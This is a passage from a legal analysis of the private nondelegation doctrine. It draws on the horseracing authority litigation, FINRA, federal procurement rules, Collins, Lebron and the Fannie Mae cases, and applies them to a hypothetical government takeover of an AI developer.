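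The Act's provisions on lawsuits are the hardest to defend, because later review cannot make up for the missing supervision. The Authority may ask a federal court for an injunction against past, present or threatened violations, and the Act gives the FTC no part in the lawsuit at any stage. Duncan contrasted this with the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it but allows the Justice Department to take over a lawsuit, block a settlement or have the case dismissed.

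The Sixth Circuit agreed that private enforcement of federal law raises difficult questions but declined to decide whether this provision was valid. The Authority had never sued under it, and Oklahoma had challenged the enforcement system as a whole rather than this one part. Justice Department lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues made a similar point to the Supreme Court in August 2026, writing in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that the Authority has never sought an injunction or issued a subpoena.

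### Can the FTC repair the Act itself?

The government's other defence relies on the 2022 amendment. If the FTC can add to and modify the Authority's rules, it can presumably write rules about enforcement. According to the Sixth Circuit, the FTC could require more proof before the Authority punishes anyone, give suspects free lawyers, or reduce the penalties. It could also order the Authority to drop a particular investigation, or require the Authority to get the FTC's permission before any enforcement action.

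The FTC has already used this power. In September 2025 the Authority proposed a rule requiring it to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil lawsuit. The FTC approved the rule on 19 December, two days after the Sixth Circuit's decision, as Sauer and colleagues told the Supreme Court.

Duncan does not think the FTC can require the Authority to get its permission before investigating or suing. Congress divided enforcement among the FTC, the Authority and the private anti-doping organisation, "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and gave the Authority the powers to investigate and to sue without mentioning FTC permission. In his view, the FTC would be rewriting the statute if it added that requirement. He found support in a separate section of the Act on deceptive practices in horse sales, under which the Authority may only "recommend" that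 the FTC take action. Congress evidently knew how to make the Authority go through the FTC, but did so only in that section.

The Sixth Circuit read the same provisions differently. In its view, the FTC's "powers and responsibilities" include the power to change the Authority's rules, so the agency stays within its assigned role when it changes them. The FTC ordinarily polices deceptive sales, which would explain why Congress reserved that work for the agency. And if the wording is unclear, courts should prefer a reading that makes the statute constitutional.

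Oklahoma also cited a Supreme Court precedent holding that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by interpreting its own powers narrowly. The Sixth Circuit replied that this rule applies when Congress has given an agency too much discretion. Here the question is whether Congress put the agency in charge of a private body, and the FTC's power to write binding rules for that body is evidence that Congress did.

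The Sixth Circuit's argument is more persuasive on subpoenas and searches. As Sauer and colleagues point out, the Act directs the Authority to propose rules on "investigatory powers", on issuing subpoenas and on access to racetracks and offices. The FTC must approve those rules and can modify them. A requirement to get permission before issuing a subpoena looks like a rule about issuing subpoenas. The government's argument is weaker on lawsuits, because none of those subjects covers them and the Act expressly provides that the Authority "may commence a civil action".

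Duncan also replied more broadly that rules about probable cause or free lawyers affect how the Authority uses its power, while the challengers objected to a private body having the power at all. But he had accepted earlier that the FTC could close the timing gap in rulemaking by adopting a rule. The two positions are consistent only if the amended Act leaves the FTC in charge of the content of the rules but itself determines who enforces them. If the Supreme Court disagrees with him about that, most of his case against the searches and subpoenas becomes much weaker.

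### What a facial challenge requires

To win a facial challenge, challengers must show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the Act would be valid. Both courts quoted this standard but applied it very differently.

The Sixth Circuit identified one valid use of the enforcement powers: penalizing a jockey who strikes a horse too often with a riding crop. Because the race is on film, the Authority needs no search or subpoena. It watches the video and proposes a penalty, and the FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself. Sauer and colleagues use the same example and conclude that the Authority would in effect be recommending a penalty.

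The example works best if the penalty takes effect only after the FTC reviews it. If the jockey has to sit out races before then, the Authority has done more than make a recommendation. But the administrative law judge or the FTC can suspend the penalty, and under the Sixth Circuit's approach a single valid use is enough to defeat the challenge.

Duncan thought the flaw lay in the statute's design, so he did not look for individual examples. If Congress gave enforcement power to the wrong body, every use of it is invalid. The Sixth Circuit accepts that some structural flaws work this way. For example, an official whose appointment violates the Constitution may not exercise even modest power. The main question is whether inadequate supervision is that kind of flaw. It probably is if subordination describes a permanent relationship between the private body and the agency. But if a private body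 can be subordinate for one task and not for another, courts have to examine each use separately. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for both views, since the Supreme Court first considered the overall relationship between the FCC and its administrator and then looked closely at the one task in dispute.

Because of this standard, the Sixth Circuit approved less than the outcome suggests. It did not hold that the Authority may search a barn without FTC permission. It left open whether the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the Authority's investigators, and whether people in the sport give up their objections when they register. Because both sides assumed that a private body's role is always lawful if the body is subordinate to an agency, the court assumed it too.

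### The comparison with stockbrokers

Congress modelled the Act on the system for policing stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, proposes rules for brokerage firms and disciplines those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules, can change them, and can review the penalties afresh. Courts have upheld versions of this arrangement since the 1950s, and the Sixth Circuit took those decisions as strong support for the Authority.

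Duncan answered that the older cases mostly concerned the SEC's control over rules, and that none of them considered whether a private body could hold executive power. He also thought the SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The table gives his reading of the two statutes and adds the power to review penalties.

| Power of the federal agency | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority |
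|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the 2022 amendment |
| Review its penalties afresh | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate violations and issue subpoenas itself | Yes | No |
| Sue violators in court | Yes, and FINRA cannot | No, only the Authority can |
| Take over or withdraw the enforcement role | Yes | No |
| Remove the private body's directors | Yes, for cause | No |

These differences matter because an agency that can dismiss a private body's directors, or take its work away, can influence decisions it never formally reviews. FINRA's leaders know that the SEC could replace them. If the FTC disapproves of how the Authority conducts searches, it can change the rules or reverse the penalties, but it has to keep working with the same people.

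Even the SEC's extensive powers over FINRA are not always enough. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage firm from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have forced the firm to shut down, making any later review pointless.

The Sixth Circuit said *Alpine* illustrated its own approach, because the firm had challenged a specific action against it and won without invalidating the whole system. The court wrote that a company could bring the same kind of case if the Authority ever forced it out of business before the FTC could act. *Alpine* therefore marks some common ground, since even a court that generally accepts later review may insist on prior approval when the penalty would do irreparable damage. The Fifth Circuit would also require prior approval for the investigation.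 Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA's own powers are constitutional, so brokerage firms in Texas and its neighbours may yet use his reasoning to challenge those powers.

### The petitions at the Supreme Court

Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. Oklahoma and its allies petitioned first, on 15 May 2026, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). After losing in the Fifth Circuit, the Authority filed its own petition on 10 August, and the federal government filed one four days later.

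The government wants the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition until it decides that case. Sauer and colleagues argue that the justices should directly review the reasoning of the only appeals court that has struck down the enforcement provisions. Oklahoma also challenges the rulemaking system, on which the appeals courts agree.

Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company that lost a separate argument in the Fifth Circuit, has also petitioned the Supreme Court, contending that the Authority's directors are federal officers who were not properly appointed. The website Supreme Court Report at one point estimated a 28 percent chance that the Court would grant this petition, compared with about 4 percent for a typical paid petition. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a brief urging the justices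 to take up the appointments question together with the private delegation question.

The justices were due to discuss the Fifth Circuit case at a conference in early December 2026, but no order had been reported by 5 December. The Act remains in force, though not uniformly. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* noted in June that Texas tracks could not send broadcasts of their races out of state, while Louisiana tracks still could because of an injunction against the Authority.

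If the Court takes the case, it may not say much about searches. It could reverse the Fifth Circuit just by agreeing that the riding-crop example is valid, which would leave the harder uses of the enforcement powers for later lawsuits. A ruling on whether the FTC can require prior approval by rule would be more useful to Congress, whichever way the Court decided.

### Larkfield's inspectors

Suppose Larkfield is still a private company for constitutional purposes, and a statute gives its executives the same enforcement powers as the Authority. They send inspectors into a smaller developer's offices, copy its safety records and fine it $2 million for testing a model carelessly. The developer can appeal to the Commerce Department, which considers the case afresh and can suspend the fine meanwhile. The department can also write rules for Larkfield's inspections.

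Under the Fifth Circuit's test, this statute would be invalid from the start. The executives would choose the target, carry out the search and impose the fine before any official had approved any of it. The developer could sue before an inspection took place, because the statute would already oblige it to cooperate with one. The department's power to write rules would not help unless Congress had clearly allowed the department to make the executives get permission for each step.

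In the Sixth Circuit, the developer would probably lose that early lawsuit. The department would only need to identify one valid use of the power, such as a fine for missing a public filing deadline, where both sides have the same document and nobody has to search anything. The developer would then have to wait for a specific inspection or penalty and challenge that.

The developer might well win that second lawsuit. The department can refund a $2 million fine, but it cannot undo a search in which Larkfield's inspectors learn a competitor's training methods. An order to switch off the developer's only commercial model could drive away its customers within days, much as expulsion threatened to close the brokerage firm in *Alpine*. Searches and shutdown orders would therefore be at risk in both circuits, even though the Sixth Circuit would let the statute itself stand. The horseracing scheme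 is also easier to defend in one respect, because the Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the Authority's board. Larkfield's executives would be inspecting their own competitors, which raises a separate due process problem.

A narrower statute could probably pass both tests. Officials at Commerce would choose which developers to inspect, sign every demand for records and approve each search. Larkfield's engineers could join the inspections, examine the models and recommend a penalty, but the department would decide whether to charge anyone and how much to fine them. Penalties would apply only after the department's decision, settlements would need its signature, and government lawyers would bring any lawsuit. Congress should put these requirements in the statute, since the Fifth Circuit might not let the department add them later.

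Prior approval can be quick. If a rival's model seemed to pose an immediate danger, the executives could telephone an official and ask for an emergency order, but they could not issue one themselves and seek approval the next morning.

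## Which parts of running an AI company are federal power at all?

The private nondelegation doctrine restricts only the use of federal power. It does not require officials to approve every decision that Larkfield's executives make, from the length of a training run to the choice of a cooling system, which would be impossible in practice. *Carter Coal* distinguished producing coal from regulating other producers, and Larkfield's executives need no supervision under the doctrine for work that resembles production.

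That distinction is harder to make once the government directs the company, because a decision about the company's product may also decide a question of federal policy.

### What makes a power executive

In the horseracing case, Duncan's list of "quintessentially executive functions" covers investigating, searching, penalising and suing. He drew it from Supreme Court decisions about quite different bodies. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) treats opening an investigation as an executive act, and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) does the same for lawsuits that vindicate public rights. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court also classed setting enforcement priorities and seeking large penalties from private parties as executive. These cases concerned the appointment, supervision or dismissal of federal officials, so they did not decide what a private person may do. Duncan extended them to private bodies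 by relying on the vesting clauses.

Every large company investigates, searches and sues, so the names of these activities do little to show which are federal power. Larkfield's security team may examine an engineer's work laptop after a leak. Its lawyers may sue a supplier over faulty chips, and its sales staff may charge a customer for paying late. Contracts and ordinary private law allow all of this. By contrast, a developer has to let a federal inspector in even if it never agreed to be inspected.

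Duncan gives the example of a racetrack that the Authority threatened with sanctions unless it repaired a railing. If the track's own manager had ordered the same repair, nobody would have thought he was using federal power.

Most of Larkfield's daily work is therefore clearly not an exercise of federal power. Before the takeover, the executives could hire researchers, choose experiments and keep the data centres running without a federal statute.

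But some federal power involves no force. Deciding how to spend money that Congress has appropriated is a public responsibility, even though anyone can sign a cheque. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court described "interpreting a law enacted by Congress to implement the legislative mandate" as the very essence of executing the law. The official in that case, the Comptroller General, calculated spending cuts under a deficit-reduction law, without searching premises or fining anyone. A statute that required Larkfield's executives to run the company "in the national interest" would also give them a legislative mandate to interpret, and a court would have to decide whether that alone made their work an exercise of federal power.

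### The rules for government contractors

The executive branch pays contractors to do much of its work, so it has long had to decide which work to keep for its own employees. Its rules reserve "inherently governmental functions" for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* identifies two main definitions, one in a statute and one in government policy, and notes concern that having several definitions may have let contractors do work that officials should do.

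The statutory definition comes from Congress's *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998*, known as the FAIR Act. It covers any function so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. That would be almost circular by itself, but the FAIR Act adds that such functions require either discretion in applying federal authority or value judgements in making decisions for the government. Its examples include:

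- committing the United States to act, or not to act, by contract, regulation or order;
- protecting national interests through diplomacy, military action or court proceedings;
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
- appointing or directing federal officers and employees;
- exerting ultimate control over federal property or money.

The definition does not normally cover gathering information or giving advice. It also leaves out routine internal work such as guarding buildings and maintaining facilities.

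Congress wrote the FAIR Act to identify government work that private companies could do. Each year, agencies must list the activities their employees perform that are not inherently governmental. A company that wants to do work an agency left off its list can challenge the omission.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, bars agencies from using contracts for inherently governmental functions (*7.503 Policy*, 2026). The section lists 20 examples of these functions, followed by 19 kinds of work that contractors may generally do. Several entries on the first list have natural counterparts on the second.

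| Reserved for officials | Generally open to contractors |
|---|---|
| Determining the content and application of regulations | Helping to develop regulations |
| Approving federal licences and inspections | Providing inspection services |
| Voting on the board that selects a supplier | Voting on the board that evaluates the bids |
| Directing intelligence operations | Constructing buildings that resist electronic eavesdropping |
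| Terminating a contract | Helping to evaluate another contractor's performance |

In each pair the contractor prepares or assists, and an official decides. The Supreme Court accepted a similar division of labour in *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research*. The FAR is stricter in one respect. Under it, a permitted task may come close to being inherently governmental because of how the contractor performs it or how the agency supervises it. Before inviting bids, the agency must state in writing that the work includes no inherently governmental functions, and it must consider how far the arrangement would restrict officials' discretion. So if nobody at Commerce understood Larkfield's advice well enough to reject it, a procurement lawyer would have more reason to worry than a constitutional lawyer.

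The wording of these rules is changing. The codified edition dates from 13 March 2026, but almost every agency has adopted simplified substitute text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The substitute Part 7 of the FAR keeps all 20 examples in plainer language. On 23 June the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, formally proposed moving the subject to Part 37, on service contracts. By 18 September it had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings but had not said when it would finish, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

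The substitute text of Part 37 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires agencies to assign enough qualified employees to supervise contractors whose recommendations may influence official decisions. The contractors' staff must generally identify themselves as contractors in meetings, and their documents must show who wrote them.

Part 37 also bars agencies from using advisory contracts for policy-making, decision-making or managerial work that is the direct responsibility of their officials. Suppose Commerce became Larkfield's conservator, took over the board's powers, and hired the old executives as consultants to run the company. A competitor could argue that management had become the department's direct responsibility and that the consulting contract was unlawful. The executives would be safer if they stayed on Larkfield's payroll.

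Another of its rules is in tension with the private nondelegation doctrine. Unless a statute allows it, an agency may not supervise a contractor's workers as if they were its own employees, because that would bypass the civil service laws on hiring. The doctrine, however, gives the department a reason to keep control. Commerce could satisfy both by controlling particular decisions, such as whether to issue a penalty, while leaving Larkfield's managers to supervise their staff.

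The procurement rules are evidence of which decisions the government thinks its own employees should make, but they are not a constitutional test. An older policy letter reproduced by the National Academies Press stated that a function on the government's list was not necessarily inherently governmental "as a legal matter". The FAR's prohibition covers service contracts, and the FAIR Act exempts government corporations and government-controlled corporations, so neither would necessarily apply to Larkfield's own managers after a takeover. Congress can also make exceptions. For example, the FAR reserves the collection of public money for officials but allows private collection where a statute authorises it, which no statute could do if the Constitution forbade private collection.

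### Is directing the company an executive power?

The Supreme Court came closest to this question in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a case about the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the regulator and conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A 2008 statute put a single Director in charge of the agency and let the President dismiss the Director only "for cause". Shareholders of the two companies argued that this limit was unconstitutional.

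A lawyer whom the Court had appointed to defend the limit replied that a conservator takes the company's legal place. When the FHFA ran the companies, he argued, it became a private party and used no executive power. If that were right, Larkfield's executives could take over the conservator's job without receiving any federal power.

Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the argument. The FHFA did not always act as conservator, he wrote, and even when it did, its authority came from a special statute, not the general law of conservatorship. It had to interpret that statute to know what it could do, which made its work executive under *Bowsher*. He then pointed to powers that most conservators lack:

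- The FHFA could put its own interests and the public's ahead of the company's.
- The statute protected its business decisions from review by the courts.
- It could order shareholders, directors and officers to perform certain functions.
- It could issue subpoenas.
- It could place a company in conservatorship and appoint itself as conservator.

Alito concluded that the FHFA "clearly exercises executive power". Kagan disagreed with other parts of his reasoning but also thought the FHFA had "significant executive power", as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Collins v. Yellen Means for Administrative Law*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a partial dissent that the FHFA's executive power was not significant enough to require a Director whom the President could dismiss at will.

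*Collins* makes it hard to argue that Commerce would be acting as an ordinary shareholder or manager if it directed Larkfield under a takeover statute. An order to close a data centre might make commercial sense, but the department would issue it under a federal law and for public purposes.

Someone could go further and argue that everyone who carries out the department's orders exercises executive power. Larkfield's managers would be implementing a federal programme, and they would have to interpret the takeover statute whenever its goals conflicted with profit. On this view, even choosing a research project could be an exercise of executive power.

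That reads too much into *Collins*. The Court was describing the agency that controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not the employees who bought mortgages for them. The powers Alito listed included giving orders to the companies' directors and officers, which suggests that a conservator often uses its power on managers. The sentence from *Bowsher* also needs some limit, because every business has to interpret federal law to obey it, and nobody thinks a bank's compliance department is part of the executive branch. A better test is whether the interpretation binds other people or commits the government.

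*Collins* also left some room for a court to treat a conservator with only the usual powers differently from the FHFA. The statute's defender had cited *O'Melveny & Myers v. FDIC* (1994), which applied state law to an aspect of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's role as receiver for a failed savings bank. Alito did not question that decision, but said it revealed nothing about the FHFA's "distinctive authority". His point about interpreting a special statute would, however, apply to almost any takeover law that Congress wrote for an AI company.

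The danger for Larkfield is a statute that lets its executives direct the company for public purposes as well as run it. Suppose Congress told the chief executive to decide when national security should prevail over commercial success, and barred the department from overruling her. She would hold much of the authority that made the FHFA's work executive in *Collins*, and the private nondelegation doctrine would apply to her even if she never inspected a competitor.

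### Operating the laboratory

Larkfield's first power, operating the laboratory, is mostly management. Deciding what to pay a researcher or which model to train takes a lot of discretion, but not discretion in applying federal authority. Guarding the company's secrets is management too, as long as the guards act as employees of a property owner and make no arrests in the government's name.

The form of the takeover could change some of these answers. If the government only owned most of the shares, Larkfield would still employ its researchers and own its machines. In a physical seizure, the statute might make the researchers federal employees and the machines federal property. The FAR lists hiring and directing federal employees as work for officials, along with deciding which government property to dispose of and on what terms. The chief executive might then need authority from the department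 to hire a researcher or sell old processors, which she could do on her own before the seizure.

If Commerce pays Larkfield a fixed price for computing services, Larkfield can spend the proceeds like any other revenue. But if Congress appropriates $10 billion for new data centres and leaves the executives to divide it among regions, suppliers and research programmes, the executives would be exerting what the FAIR Act calls "ultimate control" over federal funds. The FAR allows a compromise, because it lets an agency authorise a contractor to buy supplies within a set price range and under other reasonable conditions. Officials could approve the budget and a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per processor, and the executives could choose which processors to buy.

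Classified work does not make Larkfield's engineers officials either. Private companies already do such work under a separate industrial security programme, which the FAR's lists mention. Larkfield could adapt a model for an intelligence agency and run it on secure machines, but its executives could not choose the agency's targets, because the FAR reserves the direction of intelligence operations for officials. They also could not conduct hearings on eligibility for security clearances, though they could decide which cleared engineers to put on a project.

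This leaves the executives broad freedom inside the company. A department worried about a training run could still order them to stop it, but they would not need its permission to start others.

### Releasing a model

The second power is much harder to classify.

The case for treating a model's release as management is that developers already decided, before any takeover, which models to sell and which to keep to themselves. The public had no general right to any of them, and a release forces nobody to use the product. Under the 2008 statute, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may propose new products, but the FHFA must approve them. The FHFA uses federal power when it approves or rejects a product, but the companies use none when they decide what they would like to sell. Larkfield's executives would be in the same position as Fannie Mae's managers if they decided only that a model was ready.

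The other side can point out that Congress would probably have taken over the company because frontier models affect national security. Executives deciding whether to release a model would have to weigh its public benefits against its dangers, which looks like the value judgement "for the Federal Government" that the FAIR Act reserves for federal employees. Foreign governments and the American public would also tend to treat a release by a government-controlled company as the government's own choice.

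The remark in *Collins* that control over the mortgage companies could affect millions of people's ability to buy homes gives this view only modest support. Alito made it to explain why the President needed to be able to dismiss the FHFA's Director, not to define executive power. Large effects alone cannot make a decision an exercise of federal power, because a private drug company would then exercise federal power whenever it launched an important medicine.

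The management argument is the better one for most releases. If Larkfield offers a faster version of an existing model, or delays one because it makes too many mistakes, the executives are making the same kind of judgement that any other developer makes. The argument weakens when a federal law gives their decision an effect that a private developer's decision would not have.

#### Refusing a government user

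Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two restrictions on the Department of War's use of Claude was a private company's decision about its terms of sale, regardless of what the government could lawfully do in response.

Government customers can protect themselves through contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a new clause on AI in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause lets the government test a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. The government holds these rights as a customer, and enforcing them does not make the supplier a public official.

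Suppose Larkfield's executives refuse to let the Army use a model to choose targets. As long as Commerce can overrule them, the refusal is a manager's decision that the owner has so far accepted. But if the takeover statute made their refusal final, private persons would decide which military uses the government could make of a company it controls. Defenders of such a statute could say that the Army could still buy a model elsewhere, and that the executives were not commanding any soldiers. That is a reasonable answer if a good substitute exists. If Larkfield had the only suitable model, the executives' veto would come much closer to setting defence policy.

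#### Clearing a dangerous model

Now suppose tests show a new Larkfield model could help a beginner attack an electricity grid. The executives think their safeguards are good enough and want to release it.

If no law restricts the release, the executives' decision is still management, even if it is reckless, because any private developer could make the same choice. The department could overrule them, but it would be using federal power to do so.

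But Congress might forbid the release of any model with such abilities unless someone certified that its safeguards were adequate. If the statute made the chief executive's certificate final, she would be lifting a federal prohibition for her own company's benefit. Her certificate would in effect be a federal licence, and the FAR reserves the approval of federal licences for officials. She would need even clearer supervision if she could also decide whether to certify a rival's model.

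A certificate that was not final would be easier to defend. American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but regulators can still investigate and force a recall. Later review works less well for an AI model. If Larkfield published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone could copy them, and an order to withdraw the model would not retrieve the copies.

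Duncan's reasoning about searches would therefore apply at least as strongly to a final safety certificate, because the harm could occur before any official had reviewed the certificate. Even the Sixth Circuit, which usually accepts later review, left open the possibility of a challenge where review would come too late. Commerce could avoid the problem by having Larkfield's scientists test the model and recommend a decision, and having an official sign the certificate before the model is released.

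## When does a seized company become part of the government?

An official has to approve Larkfield's safety certificates only if Larkfield is still a private company. If the takeover has made it a government entity, the looser public nondelegation doctrine applies instead, but a rival can then argue that the chief executive is an officer of the United States and that nobody appointed her properly.

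In the horseracing case, Duncan observed that private nondelegation and Appointments Clause objections seem mutually exclusive, because an entity is either governmental or not for constitutional purposes. Gulf Coast Racing argued that the Authority was part of the government. The horsemen's associations, which were attacking the Authority as a private body, called that claim "fundamentally incompatible" with theirs. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court may therefore have to decide whether a company is private or governmental before it knows which rule to apply.

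Whether a company is part of the government also affects how it may treat its customers. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts the government, not private businesses. A private Larkfield could refuse computing time to a magazine because the chief executive disliked the magazine's politics, but it generally could not if it were part of the government. The Supreme Court set out its main test for a company's status in a similar dispute.

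### Amtrak and the billboard

Michael Lebron made billboard displays about public issues. Amtrak refused to let him install a political one in New York's Penn Station, so he sued under the First Amendment. Amtrak replied that it was not part of the government, and Congress had written that into the 1970 statute that created the railway.

Justice Antonin Scalia (1995), in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, held that Congress's label did not decide whether Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Congress can choose whether the ordinary statutes on agency procedure apply to Amtrak and whether the railway shares the government's immunity from lawsuits, but not whether citizens have constitutional rights against it. Otherwise, the government could escape the Constitution by setting up a corporation to do its work.

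Scalia held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes where the government:

1. creates it by special law, meaning a statute about that particular company;
2. does so to further governmental objectives;
3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. Congress created it to keep passenger trains from disappearing, set detailed goals for it, and gave the President the power to appoint most of its board.

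The word "permanent" comes from a contrast Scalia drew with companies under temporary federal control. One was Conrail, a freight railway that Congress set up in the 1970s to take over the lines of bankrupt companies. Federal appointees could hold most of the seats on its board, but only while the government backed at least half of its debt. After that, control would pass to the shareholders. Scalia thought the government acted as a policymaker at Amtrak, whereas at Conrail it had been protecting its money as a creditor would.

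He did not say whether a company could become part of the government in some other way, and he did not need to, because Amtrak met every condition. That question matters a great deal for Larkfield because private founders created the company long before Congress took an interest in it.

### Performance standards for freight railroads

Lebron complained about what Amtrak had done to him. Twenty years later the Supreme Court considered whether Amtrak could regulate other companies, a question much closer to Larkfield's position.

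Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that belong to freight railroads, and federal law gives its passengers priority over freight. In 2008 Congress, worried about delays, directed Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government agency, to write performance standards together. If they did not finish within 180 days, any party involved could request binding arbitration to settle their disagreements.

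They issued the standards in 2010. Amtrak's trains had to run on time at least 80 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the route and year. Delays attributed to the owner of the track could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, or 45 minutes on a 500-mile journey. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible for each delay. If a train's punctuality averaged less than 80 percent for two consecutive quarters, the Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, could investigate. It could order a freight railroad to pay damages if the railroad had failed to give Amtrak's trains priority.

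The freight railroads' trade association sued, arguing that a private company was helping to regulate its own industry. In *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*, the trial judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that much of the case depended on whether Amtrak was private or governmental. He ruled against the association without deciding that question, because he found that public bodies had enough control over the standards either way.

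In 2013 the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. It accepted that Amtrak resembled the government in many respects, according to Railway Age's *Examining the DOT v. AAR Supreme Court decision regarding Amtrak*. But Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency and had directed it to operate for profit, and the court treated both facts as decisive. It concluded that Amtrak was a private company, so under *Carter Coal* Congress could not give it regulatory power.

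No justice defended that reasoning when the case reached the Supreme Court's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, held that Amtrak had acted as a governmental entity when it helped write the standards. As in *Lebron*, he looked past the label to the "practical reality of federal control and supervision". He relied on these facts:

- **Ownership.** The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock.
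- **The board.** The Secretary was one of nine directors. The President appointed seven others with the Senate's consent, and the executive branch believed that he could dismiss them at will. Those eight chose the ninth, Amtrak's president.
- **Goals and operations.** Congress required reduced fares for disabled and elderly passengers, a route between Louisiana and Florida, and American-made materials for most purchases above $1 million.
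- **Money.** Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies in its first 43 years.
- **Oversight.** It had an inspector general, reported every year to Congress and the President, and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

The decision rejected the D.C. Circuit's reason for striking down the standards but did not hold that they were lawful. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the railroads' remaining objections, including Amtrak's power over its own industry. Similarly, treating Larkfield as part of the government would answer only one of the objections to its executives running it.

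Kennedy discussed more facts than *Lebron*'s three conditions require, and he did not rank them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts have since considered a company's circumstances more broadly. Other courts think he merely applied *Lebron* to a railway whose status the Court had already settled. The disagreement has mattered most in lawsuits over the two companies that most resemble a seized Larkfield.

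### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities, and guarantee payment to the investors who buy them. Fannie Mae began as a government-owned body, and Congress turned it into a privately owned company in 1968. When house prices collapsed in 2008, both companies nearly failed. Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which put them into conservatorship that September.

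The Treasury supplied capital in exchange for senior preferred stock and warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock. The FHFA could not run two enormous mortgage businesses with its own staff, so it handed the daily work back to boards and managers, who acted under its authority. The appeals courts have consistently held that this conservatorship did not turn the companies into part of the government, even though it looks like a good candidate for doing so.

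#### A consultant's lawsuit

Caroline Herron was a consultant at Fannie Mae in 2009. The Treasury had hired the company to administer a federal programme that lowered struggling homeowners' mortgage payments. Fannie Mae's own executives managed the programme, and the number of modified loans counted towards their bonuses. Herron thought the company was enrolling people without checking their incomes, although many would never qualify for lasting help. She alleged that Fannie Mae ended her contract because she complained. Her suit included a claim for damages under the First Amendment, which she could bring only if Fannie Mae was part of the government.

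The D.C. Circuit ruled against her in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017). Judge David Sentelle found that the company met *Lebron*'s first two conditions, because Congress had created it to serve national housing goals, but failed the third, permanent government control. The 2008 statute allowed a conservatorship "for the purpose of reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" the company. Sentelle reasoned that all of those tasks come to an end, so the government's control was temporary even though nobody had set an end date. He added that Kennedy's reference to "practical reality" had not removed the need for permanent control. *Lebron* had already established that control over Amtrak was permanent, so the Court had no reason to discuss it again in 2015.

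Herron wanted to gather evidence that the government never intended to release Fannie Mae. Sentelle held that she did not need it, because the trial judge had already assumed she was right and dismissed her claim anyway. The outcome depended on the kind of control the statute created, whatever the officials actually planned.

#### Thirteen years and counting

Four years later, homeowners in Rhode Island brought another challenge. Fannie Mae had foreclosed on their homes without going to court, as state law and their mortgage contracts allowed. They argued that the Fifth Amendment entitled them to a hearing first. A federal judge in Rhode Island had accepted this kind of argument in another case, calling the government's control "effectively permanent" because only the government could decide when to end it.

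In *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, Judge Sandra Lynch (2021) rejected this argument for the First Circuit. She wrote that almost thirteen years of conservatorship did not make the government's control permanent, given how complicated the mortgage market is. Nor did the Treasury's warrants, since nothing required the government to keep its interest in the companies forever. She also noted signs that officials were working towards an exit. In January 2021 the Treasury had said it would try to send Congress a proposal by that September.

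Lynch also held that the FHFA itself had not acted as the government, because it had "stepped into the shoes" of a private company and used only that company's contractual rights. The Supreme Court weakened this part of her opinion two weeks later, when it held in *Collins* that the FHFA exercises executive power even as conservator. But that ruling concerned the agency, and a private company can take orders from a public agency without becoming part of it. The conclusion that Fannie Mae remained private rests separately on the third *Lebron* condition.

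Other appeals courts agree about the companies. Sentelle cited decisions from the Fourth and Sixth Circuits, and the Third Circuit has also treated permanent control as essential. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the companies' status.

#### Should permanence matter so much?

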